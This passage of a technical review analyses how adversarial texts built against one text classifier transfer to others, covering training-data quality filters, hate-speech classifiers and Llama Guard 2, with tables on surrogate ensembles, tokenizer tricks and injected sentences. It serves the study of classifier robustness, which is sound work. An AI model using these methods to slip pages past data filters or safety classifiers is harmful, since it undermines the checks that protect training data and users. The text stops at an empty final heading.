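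Other weaknesses matter more. Up to 30% of the words in a text could be changed, and dictionary synonyms can differ in meaning in context, so some of the successes may be texts whose correct label changed. There is also no comparison with random synonym swaps at the same rate, which would show how much of the 39.6% and 79.0% came from the word statistics and how much from changing words at all. Finally, all 63 models were trained on the data that supplied the word counts, which is the most favourable case for the explanation. A private filter trained on other pages might have learned other associations.

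Yuan and colleagues also found that most of the models relied on the same three words in a news headline about a computer company. When the team tried synonyms for one of those words, most of the models reacted to the same synonym. The BERT family and the character-level models relied on more words or on different ones. A single headline is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the lower success rates against BERT.

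That weak spot matches an objection to Ilyas and colleagues raised in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues tested whether the fragile features stayed useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Most of the usefulness disappeared, although ordinary features remained useful. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. BERT learned mostly by filling in hidden words, before it saw any labels, which may be why word-label statistics fooled it less. If so, shared data will produce less transfer between a filter trained only on labelled pages and one built on a pretrained encoder.

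### Agreement among good classifiers

Classifiers might also agree without sharing data. If there are only a few good ways to recognize a well-written article, developers who work separately will build similar filters, and a page that imitates accepted text well enough will pass all of them. Transfer should then persist when the training set changes and increase as classifiers improve. This explanation fits attacks that rewrite a whole page in the style of accepted text better than it fits attacks that swap a few words.

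The same text may fool different classifiers because they learn similar internal representations, but the support for this explanation is indirect. Gupta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learning. In the "Anna Karenina" kind, all successful models learn roughly the same representations. In the "snowflake" kind, models with different starting points, architectures or goals develop incompatible ones. They suggest that language models belong to the first kind, and cite work arguing that representations converge as models grow. Their own measurements are mixed, and they tested language models, not text classifiers. They ran 100 FineWeb passages through pairs of separately developed models and compared the overall structure of the representations. On a scale where 1 means identical, some pairs scored about 0.4 and others as high as 0.99.

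A toy experiment shows why accuracy alone does not make classifiers agree. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that have to store more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for different concepts must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. Pushing the input towards one concept then also moves the others, which an attack can exploit.

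Their networks had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input, and they did so with more than 95% accuracy. The team varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data, then tested attacks between networks that differed only in seed:

| Pattern in the training data | Transfer between seeds |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class appears independently | 5% |
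| Classes appear in fixed pairs | 33% |
| All classes follow one overall pattern | 98% |

When classes appear independently, many arrangements of the concepts work equally well, and training from different random seeds produces different ones. A strong pattern in how classes appear together leaves only one good arrangement, apart from rotations, and Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating the arrangement does not change the best attack. The weaknesses two accurate networks share therefore depend on how tightly the data constrains them, and networks with the same design and the same kind of data can still share almost none.

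Words and topics often occur together in language, so text classifiers are probably closer to the strongly patterned case, though this experiment did not train any models on text. The team did find overlapping directions in larger image classifiers, arranged similarly across random seeds. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also reports experiments on toy models and one standard image network suggesting that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is a sufficient but not a necessary cause.

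Another difficulty with the idea that all good quality filters converge is that "good" depends on the training labels. A filter trained to recognize school-level explanations and one trained to recognize fine prose can both be accurate by their own standards and still disagree about many pages. The DCLM classifier's poor agreement with other public filters is also hard to reconcile with convergence, even if language explains part of it.

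### Overfitting to one surrogate

Some attacks fool one classifier and almost no others. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, deliberately creates such examples. Its method rewards a change for fooling one network and penalizes it for affecting others trained in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples exist, but reply that fragile features would keep classifiers vulnerable in any case.

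Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular trained model. They repeated the training on mislabelled images, using images altered so that they would not transfer. The resulting classifiers got 11.3% and 7.8% of normal test images right, about the level of guessing, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for classifiers trained on ordinary altered images. The changes that did not transfer evidently contained little information about the data.

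They then measured how often bugs turn up when an attacker is not looking for them. They attacked one image classifier and tested the images that fooled it on four copies trained with different random seeds. A score near 0 means the copies' outputs hardly changed, and a score of 1 means they changed as if the image had really changed category.

| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
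|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest attack's successes were largely specific to one network, but almost none of the strongest attack's were. Tiny changes are enough to exploit bugs in one network, while an attacker who can make larger changes shifts to features that the copies share. This is further evidence that larger edits transfer better. For text, it suggests that a page with a few carefully chosen changes, just enough to cross one classifier's threshold, is the most likely to fail against others.

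Bugs are also easily undone by small changes to the image. When Crawford and colleagues applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts that the network had seen in training, about 95% of ordinary altered images kept their wrong label, compared with about 4% of the images built not to transfer. About 86% of the images built not to transfer went back to the correct label. A theoretical analysis in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) relates the difference between the surrogate's and the target's error on an altered image to how flat the surrogate's error is around that image. An attack that still works after small changes to the image is more likely to work on another model.

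Demontis and colleagues found a related effect when they retrained their surrogates on different samples of the same data. Attacks transferred worse when they were built against types of classifier that changed a great deal from one sample to the next. An attack can settle on a narrow peak in the surrogate's error that disappears when the surrogate is retrained.

Attackers can partly control this kind of overfitting. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* describes a family of image attacks that randomly transform the input at each step, so that the result does not depend on one surrogate's exact response. One of these attacks gained much more success in transfer than it lost against the surrogate itself.

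Attacking several surrogates at once has a similar effect. In the linear example, suppose that six public filters each have a cosine of 0.5 with the private filter and have nothing else in common. An edit along the weights of any one of them must be longer than 2.0 to pass the private filter. Averaging the six filters' weights partly cancels their individual quirks and raises the cosine with the private filter to about 0.82, so an edit of length 1.23 or so along the average is enough. Real filters share some quirks, so the gain in practice would be smaller. This cancelling may be one reason why the rules that Yuan and colleagues drew from six models worked on so many others.

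A text can also fail to transfer without being overfitted to the surrogate. In the linear example, neither filter has any blind spots, but the edit of 1.2 fails against a filter with a cosine of 0.5 because the private filter weighs words differently. A developer who has both classifiers can tell the two cases apart by retraining the surrogate with new seeds. If the text fails against most of the new copies, it was fitted to a quirk of the original surrogate, and a small change in the attack might make it transfer. If it fools the copies but still fails against the target, the target differs in something that a new seed doesn't change, such as its data, its labels or how it splits up text.

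## Classifiers that differ in seed, architecture or tokenization

If a developer trains a private filter on the same pages and labels as a public one, how well it is protected depends on which part of the model differs. Yuan and colleagues compared the parts one at a time, using their 63 models. The 2020 study tested classifiers of that time, so its percentages are a poor guide to current filters, but its ranking of the differences is more useful.

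### Changing one part at a time

Sixty of the 63 models form a grid that varies architecture, depth and input representation. Each is an LSTM, a CNN or a two-way LSTM, which processes text in both directions, and has one to six layers. Most split text into whole words and start from either random word vectors or one of three public sets of vectors learned from large text collections. One of those sets comes from the fastText project, but none of the 63 models is a fastText classifier like the DCLM filter. Some models split text into single characters, and others combine words and characters through ELMo, a pretrained network. The remaining three models are BERT and its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split text into word pieces.

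The team used two attacks that replace words with dictionary synonyms of the same part of speech. The greedy attack changes the most influential words first. The genetic attack produces many altered versions of a text by combining earlier ones, and keeps the best.

Yuan and colleagues tested, for example, how architecture affects transfer to a two-layer, word-based LSTM. They optimized texts against a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM that matched it in every other respect, then compared the transfer rate with the base rate, which is the rate between two copies of the target LSTM. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

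| What differs | News, greedy attack | News, genetic attack | Film reviews, greedy attack | Film reviews, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Starting word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, which is good evidence for the ranking, but the effect sizes are much less consistent. A change in tokenization lowers the greedy attack's transfer by almost 29 points and the genetic attack's by no more than 5.

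The genetic attack's small losses do not show by themselves that it transfers well, because that also depends on how many of its texts transfer between copies of a model. If 90% do, a loss of 3 points leaves 87%, and a different design gives almost no protection. If only 10% do, the same loss leaves 7%, and the attack was never much of a threat to a second model. The small losses do show that a developer cannot count on a new tokenizer to lower every attack's transfer rate by 29 points.

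### What a new seed changes

The table measures losses from the base transfer rate between classifiers that differ only in seed, so a change of seed counts as zero. It reduces transfer least because the two classifiers still share the same architecture, tokenization and training examples. They therefore learn most of the same associations between words and labels, and differ mainly in where the decision boundary lies near a given text.

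Yuan and colleagues list transfer rates between 53% and 69% for five pairs of word-based models with identical settings, apparently copies trained with different seeds, so about a third to almost half of the adversarial texts that fooled one copy did not fool the other.

A security study at Google, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), found a sharper drop. It attacked Magika, a public classifier that identifies a file's type from its bytes. Gmail used Magika to send attachments to the right malware scanner. Like a text filter, Magika classifies a sequence of discrete units, and the attacker can change only a few of them.

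With full access to the model, changing ten bytes fooled it about 90% of the time. When the team built the altered files against a copy it had trained, ten-byte changes fooled the original model only 35% of the time. Even if every file that fooled the original had also fooled the copy, the transfer rate would be about 39%. Some of the drop may come from differences in training data, because the team trained its copies on 20 million files it had collected to resemble the original training set.

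A simple model shows how two nearly identical classifiers can disagree this often. Suppose an attack stops when a text is a distance m past the surrogate's threshold, and that the copies' scores for the same text differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of s. The chance that the text also fools the other copy is then:

P(transfer) = Φ( (m − b) / s )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and b is the amount by which the surrogate's score overstates how far the text has moved. If s is 0.5 and b is zero, a text that stops 0.2 past the threshold transfers 66% of the time, and one that stops 1.0 past it transfers 98% of the time. Stopping early is therefore enough to produce transfer rates like those of Yuan and colleagues.

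Random differences between the copies cannot produce a rate below 50%, since a text that has just crossed one copy's threshold should be about as likely to be above the other's as below it. The likely reason for lower rates is overfitting to the surrogate. Some of the chosen edits work only because the surrogate responds too strongly to them, which makes b positive. With b at 0.4, the text that stops 0.2 past the threshold transfers only 34% of the time.

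The numbers are invented, but under this model seeds should matter least in a filter like FineWeb-Edu, where a new seed affects only the linear regression on top of the frozen encoder. That regression has essentially one best solution, so two seeds should give almost the same scores, s and b would both be close to zero, and nearly every text would transfer. Changing the seed is a defence only for networks in which developers train more of the weights, and even then a weak one, because an attacker can push the text further past the threshold.

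### Transfer is better in one direction

The next table gives the greedy attack's transfer rates on news stories, averaged over all models of each type. "BERT" here means all three models of the BERT family.

| Texts optimized against | Target LSTM | Target two-way LSTM | Target CNN | Target BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Two-way LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
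| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

The 44.8% transfer rate between LSTMs is an average over models that differ in tokenization, word vectors and depth. It is therefore not a base transfer rate, and it is lower than the 53% to 69% between copies because of those differences.

Texts optimized against an LSTM fooled BERT models 19.0% of the time, while texts optimized against BERT models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. A text that fools one BERT model is nearly as likely to fool a CNN as to fool another model in the BERT family.

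The asymmetry could arise because BERT relies on more of the words in a text. An attack on BERT would then have to change more words, and the larger edit would be more than enough to fool a simpler model. Consistent with this, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that the attack changed 22.0% of the words in a news story to fool BERT, compared with 15.2% for a CNN.

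However, BERT differs from the other models in architecture, word pieces and pretraining, so the 19.0% reflects all three. The result also means that an author who does not know the target's design would do better to optimize against the harder model, at least for this kind of attack.

### TextFooler's early transfer test

Jin and colleagues ran one of the early transfer tests on text classifiers. They took film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one model and measured how accurately two other models classified them. High accuracy therefore means little transfer, whereas in most tables on the subject a higher number means more transfer. Here are the results beside each of the two models' accuracy on ordinary reviews.

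| Altered to fool | Target | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy on altered reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | LSTM | 89.8% | 84.9% | 4.9 |
| CNN | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% | 0.7 |
| LSTM | CNN | 89.2% | 74.9% | 14.3 |
| LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 87.9% | 3.0 |
| BERT | CNN | 89.2% | 84.1% | 5.1 |
| BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% | 4.7 |

Direct attacks reduced the same models' accuracy to 0.0% (CNN), 0.3% (LSTM) and 13.6% (BERT). The drops in the table are small by comparison, and texts that had fooled the CNN barely affected BERT's accuracy. The drops may slightly understate the effect, because the altered reviews were all made from reviews that the source model had classified correctly. Those reviews were probably easier than average, so the other models would have done better than usual on the originals.

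The weak transfer fits Xu and colleagues' explanation that TextFooler changes too little of the text. It altered only 3.5% to 6.1% of the words in these reviews, which average 215 words.

On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack altered about 18% of the words and the other models' accuracy dropped by 22 to 35 points. Some of the models' changed answers were probably correct. Jin and colleagues give an example in which replacing "kid" with "girl" means the second sentence no longer follows from the first. Human judges gave the altered text the same label as the original 85% of the time on this task and 92% of the time on a set of short film reviews.

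Jin and colleagues conclude that transfer is moderate, and that texts built against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer better. Their figures support the second conclusion only weakly. Across both tasks there were four targets other than BERT, and texts built against BERT did more damage than texts built against the other source on only one of them. Yuan and colleagues report that texts built against BERT transfer slightly worse than others on average. An attacker who builds texts against BERT has a better chance against other BERT-like models and loses little against the rest.

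### Why tokenization matters most

Attacks that swap words exploit how word-based models process individual words. When Yuan and colleagues replaced "Storage" in the computer-company headline with "entrepot", "storehouse", "warehousing" or "repositing", one word-based model's confidence in the right answer fell by exactly the same amount each time, 0.58 on a logarithmic scale. In other word-based models, too, the change in confidence was the same for each of these words. Probably none of the models had a vector for these rare words, so they treated each one as the same unknown word.

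Replacing a word with a rare synonym that is missing from a model's vocabulary amounts to deleting the word. The edit transfers because every other model with the same vocabulary also loses the word. A character-based model still receives the letters, and in this test it gave the four words different values, from 0.02 to 0.23.

The transfer rates show the same divide. On news stories, texts optimized against word-based models fooled other word-based models 39% to 50% of the time, but fooled character-based models only 21% to 22% of the time. Texts optimized against character-based models fooled word-based models 23% to 26% of the time and other character-based models 38.6% of the time.

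A shared tokenizer can also preserve a weakness when the training data changes. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested versions of Laya, an open model that answers a question about a text by picking one of several options. All use ModernBERT, an encoder much newer than BERT, but they were trained on different examples. Khan and P applied the same fixed edits to 566 texts and counted how often each version's originally correct answer became wrong, or its answer switched to the option the attacker wanted.

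| Edit | Success against five versions of the model |
|---|---|
| Added sentences that name the answer the attacker wants | 49.6%, 24.1%, 20.1%, 0.7%, 44.3% |
| Typing errors, look-alike letters and invisible characters | 22.8%, 19.1%, 21.5%, 18.8%, 20.6% |
| Other tricks with unusual characters | 36.2%, 34.9%, 34.9%, 35.3%, 35.7% |

Training on examples of injected sentences cut the success rate of sentence injection from 24.1% to 0.7%, but the character edits worked about equally well on all five versions. These edits change how the tokenizer splits the text, and all five versions use the same tokenizer. Khan and P found that the damage grew with the number of extra tokens an edit produced.

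The edits were fixed in advance rather than optimized against a surrogate, so these are not transfer rates. Two versions could also each fail on 35% of the texts without failing on the same ones. Still, the result suggests that a public encoder retrained on private labels keeps its weakness to odd characters.

An experiment on Magika offers a rough parallel to a secret tokenizer. The public version takes its input from the start, middle and end of a file. Nasr and colleagues trained a target that took slightly different stretches, at positions the attacker did not know, and attacks from a single surrogate became much less successful. They then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions and attacked them together, which raised the success rate above 90%. The secrecy helped only until the attacker had enough computation to cover the possibilities. Few tokenizers are in common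 use for text, so covering them would take much less computation.

### Attacking several models at once

Yuan and colleagues also optimized texts against small groups of models, averaging the members' scores. They chose each group with a search procedure that favoured groups whose texts, between them, transferred well to every model in the pool. For comparison, a senior researcher picked groups by hand, starting with the model whose texts transferred best and adding models unlike those already chosen. The automatically chosen groups did better in most cases, especially when they were small.

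Adversarial documents crafted against groups of either kind transferred better than those crafted against single models, and some groups beat the average base transfer rate. Beyond six models, each extra model improved transfer by less.

This is partly because a seventh model mostly repeats a kind that a group of six already has. For each combination of dataset and attack, the best group of six includes RoBERTa and models that use at least three of the four ways of splitting text (words, characters, both together, and word pieces).

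The other part shows up even when no two models are alike. The earlier calculation for averaged linear filters assumed that the public filters had nothing in common except what they shared with the private one. It is more realistic to give every pair of filters, public or private, the same cosine c. If the attacker averages k public filters, the cosine between the average and the private filter is:

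cosine = c · √( k / (1 + (k − 1) · c) )

| Public filters averaged | Cosine, public filters otherwise unrelated | Cosine, every pair at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

In the right-hand column, the cosine cannot exceed the square root of c, which is 0.71 here, because averaging removes the public filters' quirks but cannot reproduce the private filter's, however many public filters are used. Six filters give about three quarters of the possible gain.

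The limit is much higher when the models are closely related. If copies with different seeds have a cosine of 0.9, the limit is 0.95, almost as good as having the target itself. The Magika results agree with this. Adding even one more retrained copy helped noticeably, and with enough copies the attack was nearly as effective as a direct one. Combining surrogates of different architectures also improved transfer to a target whose architecture the attacker did not know, though it could not guarantee success.

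### Newer attacks and language models as targets

In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, an LSTM and a CNN, all trained on the same data. They took one model as the target and attacked the other four together, changing the weight given to each of the four between runs to produce different versions of each text. They then submitted up to ten versions to the target and counted the attack as successful if any version fooled it.

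| Data | BERT | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 58.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| Long film reviews | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

These rates look far higher than those of Yuan and colleagues, but they count a text as a success if at least one of its versions works. If at least one of ten versions succeeds for 60% of texts, the share of individual versions that succeed could be anywhere from 6%, when only one version of each of those texts works, to 60%, when all ten do. The 60% rate is relevant to someone who can publish ten versions of a page, but it is a poor guide to the chance that any one page passes.

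The same test is useful for comparing attacks because each group method had ten attempts. A version of TextFooler aimed at several models fooled BERT on 12.7% of news stories, and the word-replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues fooled it on 22.4%. The elaborate parts of the new method contributed little on news, where it still reached 57.3% with random weights for the surrogates.

Liu and colleagues also tested a BERT model they trained on texts altered by HotFlip, another attack. The attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 33.3% on news but only from 99.1% to 85.4% on long film reviews.

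The attack then targeted three language models that classified texts by following instructions, with RoBERTa, ALBERT, the LSTM and the CNN as surrogates.

| Target | News stories | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

Small classifiers can therefore serve as surrogates for a much larger model of another kind that learned the task without those training labels. The news results are weaker evidence than the Yelp results because the language models classified only 75% to 82% of the unmodified stories correctly. This suggests that many stories are close to the line between two topics, so trying ten slightly different wordings might change an answer by chance. Testing ten random rewordings of each text would show how often that happens. On Yelp reviews, the language models were right about 94% of the time, so chance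 is a less likely explanation for the success rates of 64% to 73%. Some of those successes could still come from synonym swaps that weaken the sentiment.

All three language models are old and small compared with those available in 2026, so the results are better evidence about cheap labelling models than about the strongest current ones.

### From a fastText filter to an encoder filter

Developers of training data mostly choose between fastText and encoder quality filters, but none of these experiments tests transfer between the two. *TextBugger* (2018), an attack that mixes misspellings with word swaps, comes closer because one of its targets was a public fastText sentiment model for reviews. A direct attack changed that model's answer on 85.4% of long film reviews and 65.5% of short ones. *TextBugger* also tested texts built against a linear model, a CNN and an LSTM on other classifiers,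 including fastText, and describes the transfer as moderate. But the fastText model was trained on Amazon product reviews, so it differed from the source models in training data as well as design.

The best available guess at the effect of design alone comes from Yuan and colleagues' figures. Texts optimized against word-based models fooled the BERT family about 17% of the time, while texts optimized against the BERT family fooled word-based models 33% to 35% of the time. If quality filters behave similarly, a page written to pass an encoder filter would pass a fastText filter about twice as often as a page written to pass a fastText filter would pass an encoder filter.

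Applying these results to fastText web filters is a long extrapolation. The texts were news stories of about 40 words, and the word-based models were neural networks that used word order in several ways. A fastText filter averages over the whole page, so swapping a few words in a long article will hardly change the score, and an author would have to change many more. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers are both public, so anyone who builds filters could test transfer directly by optimizing one group of pages against each and measuring the base transfer rates on retrained copies.

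## Classifiers trained on other data or other labels

A developer can change a filter's training data instead of its design. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers. The training data were Wikipedia discussions labelled for personal attacks and several sets of tweets. When they retrained four designs on each of four datasets, the designs' F1 scores on any one dataset differed by at most 0.07. The scores fell sharply when they tested each trained classifier on the datasets it had not seen.

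| Trained to recognize | F1 on its own dataset | F1 on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia (two classifiers) | 0.86 | 0.24 to 0.50 |
| Hateful tweets, as opposed to offensive or ordinary ones | 0.70 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Racist or sexist tweets (two classifiers) | 0.78 and 0.83 | 0.14 to 0.47 |
| Hateful tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.50 |

The team concluded that the type of data and the labelling criteria matter more than the architecture. But the datasets differ in both their texts and what counts as hateful, so the table can't show which of the two matters more. A developer who wants a different filter could collect new texts and label them by the same rules, relabel the same texts, or define the category differently. These changes may affect an attack differently.

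Three of the classifiers trained on tweets had some of the lowest scores, 0.11 to 0.14, on the Wikipedia comments. About 12% of those comments are personal attacks, so a classifier that flagged every comment would score about 0.10. These three must therefore have flagged nearly every comment, and their low scores have little to do with hate speech.

### Disagreement on ordinary text

The transfer rate counts only texts that both classifiers blocked before the change, so classifiers that disagree this much may still share adversarial documents.

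Suppose two classifiers add up a value for each word and block a comment if the total is above 1. The first gives a personal insult 2 points and a sexist slur nothing, and the second does the reverse. Both subtract half a point for each friendly word. Out of 100 hateful comments, 45 contain only an insult, 45 only a slur and 10 both. The classifiers agree on only 10 of the 100. But adding three friendly words to any of those 10 lowers both totals from 2 to 0.5, so the transfer rate is 100%.

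The disagreement still matters to a developer, because the second classifier lets through 45 of the 100 comments before anyone alters them. Conversely, Yuan and colleagues' copies with different seeds presumably agreed on most ordinary texts, but only 53% to 69% of the adversarial texts transferred.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested simple fixed edits on the hateful texts in each classifier's own test set. The table gives the F1 score on the hateful class before and after two of these edits. The "character" models read short runs of letters, and the others read whole words.

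| Training data and design | Unaltered | All spaces removed | Common words added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks, character model 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Wikipedia attacks, character model 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Hateful against all other tweets, neural network | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Racist or sexist tweets, neural network 1 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Racist or sexist tweets, neural network 2 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
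| Tweets on refugees and Muslims, neural network | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Hateful, offensive or neither, linear word model | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Removing the spaces broke every word-based classifier, whatever its training data, because the whole comment became one unknown word.

The added words are a better test of the effect of training data. Their effect varied widely, even between two networks trained on the same racist and sexist tweets, so some of the variation comes from design. The figures are not transfer rates, because nobody optimized these edits against a surrogate and each classifier had its own test texts. They do show that classifiers with little agreement on ordinary text can have the same weakness. The team also combined the two kinds of edit, joining the words together and adding one friendly word, in nine sentences that Perspective had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 for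 toxicity. All nine scores fell to 0.37 or below, which Perspective labeled unlikely to be toxic.

### New texts under the same labelling rules

The closest test of changing only the training texts comes from sentiment classifiers. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for short, fluent phrases that make a classifier misclassify any review that follows them. They excluded sentiment words from the phrases, so the correct label should not change. They used two datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains short film reviews, and a set of longer reviews from the film site IMDB. Both label reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the target classifier lost.

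| Phrase optimized against | Target | Loss on positive reviews | Loss on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, short reviews | BERT, short reviews | 14 | 51 |
| BERT, short reviews | LSTM, short reviews | 41 | 25 |
| LSTM, short reviews | LSTM, IMDB reviews | 29 | 18 |
| LSTM, IMDB reviews | LSTM, short reviews | 34 | 30 |

The average loss was about 33 points when only the architecture changed and about 28 when only the data changed. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the results vary so much between positive and negative reviews. Eight-word phrases optimized directly against the LSTM for short reviews made it lose 62 points on positive reviews and 74 on negative ones. Phrases transferred from IMDB caused roughly half that loss, although they may not have been the same length.

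The transfer rate is a little higher if we count only the reviews that the target originally got right. The IMDB classifier correctly classified about 90% of unaltered positive reviews, so a 29-point drop in accuracy means that the phrase fooled it on at least 32% of the reviews it had got right.

New texts can change a classifier's behaviour a great deal even when the labelling rules stay the same. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) trained five pretrained encoders and similar models on several hate-speech datasets for *What Did You Learn To Hate?* One dataset contained tweets about immigrants, and models trained on its training tweets got F1 scores of 38 to 42 out of 100 on its test tweets. Models trained on a different, more general dataset scored 19 to 28 points higher on the same test. The team thinks that the training and test tweets in the immigrant dataset differ a lot from each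 other. A developer who uses a public filter's labelling guide will therefore not necessarily get a similar private filter, and one who writes a new guide will not necessarily get a very different filter.

### The same texts with new labels

Relabelling the training texts should protect a classifier less than replacing them if the new annotators disagree with the old ones roughly at random. Suppose again that the word "gripping" appears in 40 good film reviews and 10 bad ones, and that new annotators change one label in five, regardless of the words in the review. Of the 40 good reviews, 32 keep their label, and 2 of the bad ones become good, so the word now appears in 34 good reviews and 16 bad ones. A classifier trained on the new labels still associates the word with good reviews, but less strongly. Replacing "gripping" with a word that appears mostly in bad reviews will still lower a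 review's score.

The association reverses only if the annotators disagree mainly about reviews that contain the word. Such systematic disagreement usually comes from different definitions of the label, as with the two Dolma filters, which treat merely obscene comments in opposite ways.

Two of the classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested come close to an experiment on relabelling. Both learned from the same tweets, but one had three labels (hateful, offensive and neither) and the other had two (hateful and not hateful). Adding common words barely affected the three-label classifier but cut the two-label classifier's score from 0.43 to 0.04. The team's explanation is that most of the tweets that weren't hateful were offensive, and everyday words seldom signal offensive speech. But offensive tweets also made up about four fifths of the two-label classifier's "not hateful" class, which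 should have protected it too. One classifier is also a linear model and the other a neural network, which could account for the whole difference in results.

### A different definition of the category

Changing the definition of a label has a large effect on classifiers' scores on ordinary text. Bourgeade and colleagues point out that some of their datasets label only misogyny, so a racist tweet without misogyny counts as harmless. Models trained on general hate speech scored 51 to 61 on a set of sexist tweets, while models trained on that set scored 86 to 87. Scores dropped by only about 10 points when models were trained and tested on different datasets that both covered general hate speech.

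Classifiers trained on different labels may still rely on the same words. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five of their classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four flagged 60% to 77% of the tweets as hateful, although they had been trained on different categories, such as personal attacks and racism. The fifth flagged only 11%, mainly because many of the words were missing from its vocabulary and it associated unknown words with harmless tweets. The other four all seem to have used swearing as a cue, so disguising the swear words in a comment would probably affect all of them.

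A developer can also change the definition without any training, by asking a new question of a model that can answer many questions. *FlipJev* (2026) tested endings that change such a model's answer when added to a document. An ending found with a question about computer science, on the full text of scientific papers, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, each with its own question. Each dataset had only 20 documents. The same model answered every question, so this is not transfer between classifiers, but it suggests that keeping the question private is weak protection when the model is public.

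### From BERT and RoBERTa to Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga changed the training data, the label definition and the model design at the same time. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, each trained once on Jigsaw and once on ToxiGen, and measured transfer to Llama Guard 2. The transfer rates below, listed by source, are from the September 2026 version of their paper.

| Texts optimized against | Transfer rate, all texts | Transfer rate, toxic texts |
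|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT, trained on ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |

A direct attack on Llama Guard 2, using its gradients, succeeded on 80.45% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. This figure probably includes texts the model had already misclassified, because it classifies only about 69% of unaltered ToxiGen texts correctly. If so, the attack still succeeded on at least 72% of the texts the model had classified correctly, so the gap between direct and transferred attacks remains.

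Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture, but the table does not support the claim about architecture. On both datasets, texts optimized against BERT transferred more often than texts optimized against RoBERTa, by a factor of about 1.7 for all texts and about 1.4 for toxic ones. The experiment also used only one target, so it can't show what would happen with a target of another architecture.

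The effect of the dataset is also weaker than it looks. Transfer from ToxiGen was more than four times as common as transfer from Jigsaw over all texts, but only about 1.6 times as common for toxic texts. The rest of the difference comes from the mix of texts. Only 8% of the attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic, compared with about half of the ToxiGen statements. An attack on a harmless comment succeeds only if the comment gets flagged, and Llama Guard 2 rarely flags anything in Jigsaw, so most of those attacks were bound to fail.

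Even the Jigsaw figures for toxic texts are based on few comments. Llama Guard 2 caught only about 38 (6.5%) of the 583 toxic comments in the attacked sample. The reported 26.3% and 18.9% match 10 out of 38 and 7 out of 37. A difference of a few comments would considerably change the comparison with ToxiGen.

At most, these results show that attacks transfer less visibly to a target whose policy does not cover the texts. Attacks on Jigsaw comments can still transfer. The TaeBench attacks also started from Jigsaw comments, and they raised the miss rate of the first Llama Guard by about 33 points. That model caught more than half of those comments before they were altered.

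### Offensive-language classifiers and Perspective

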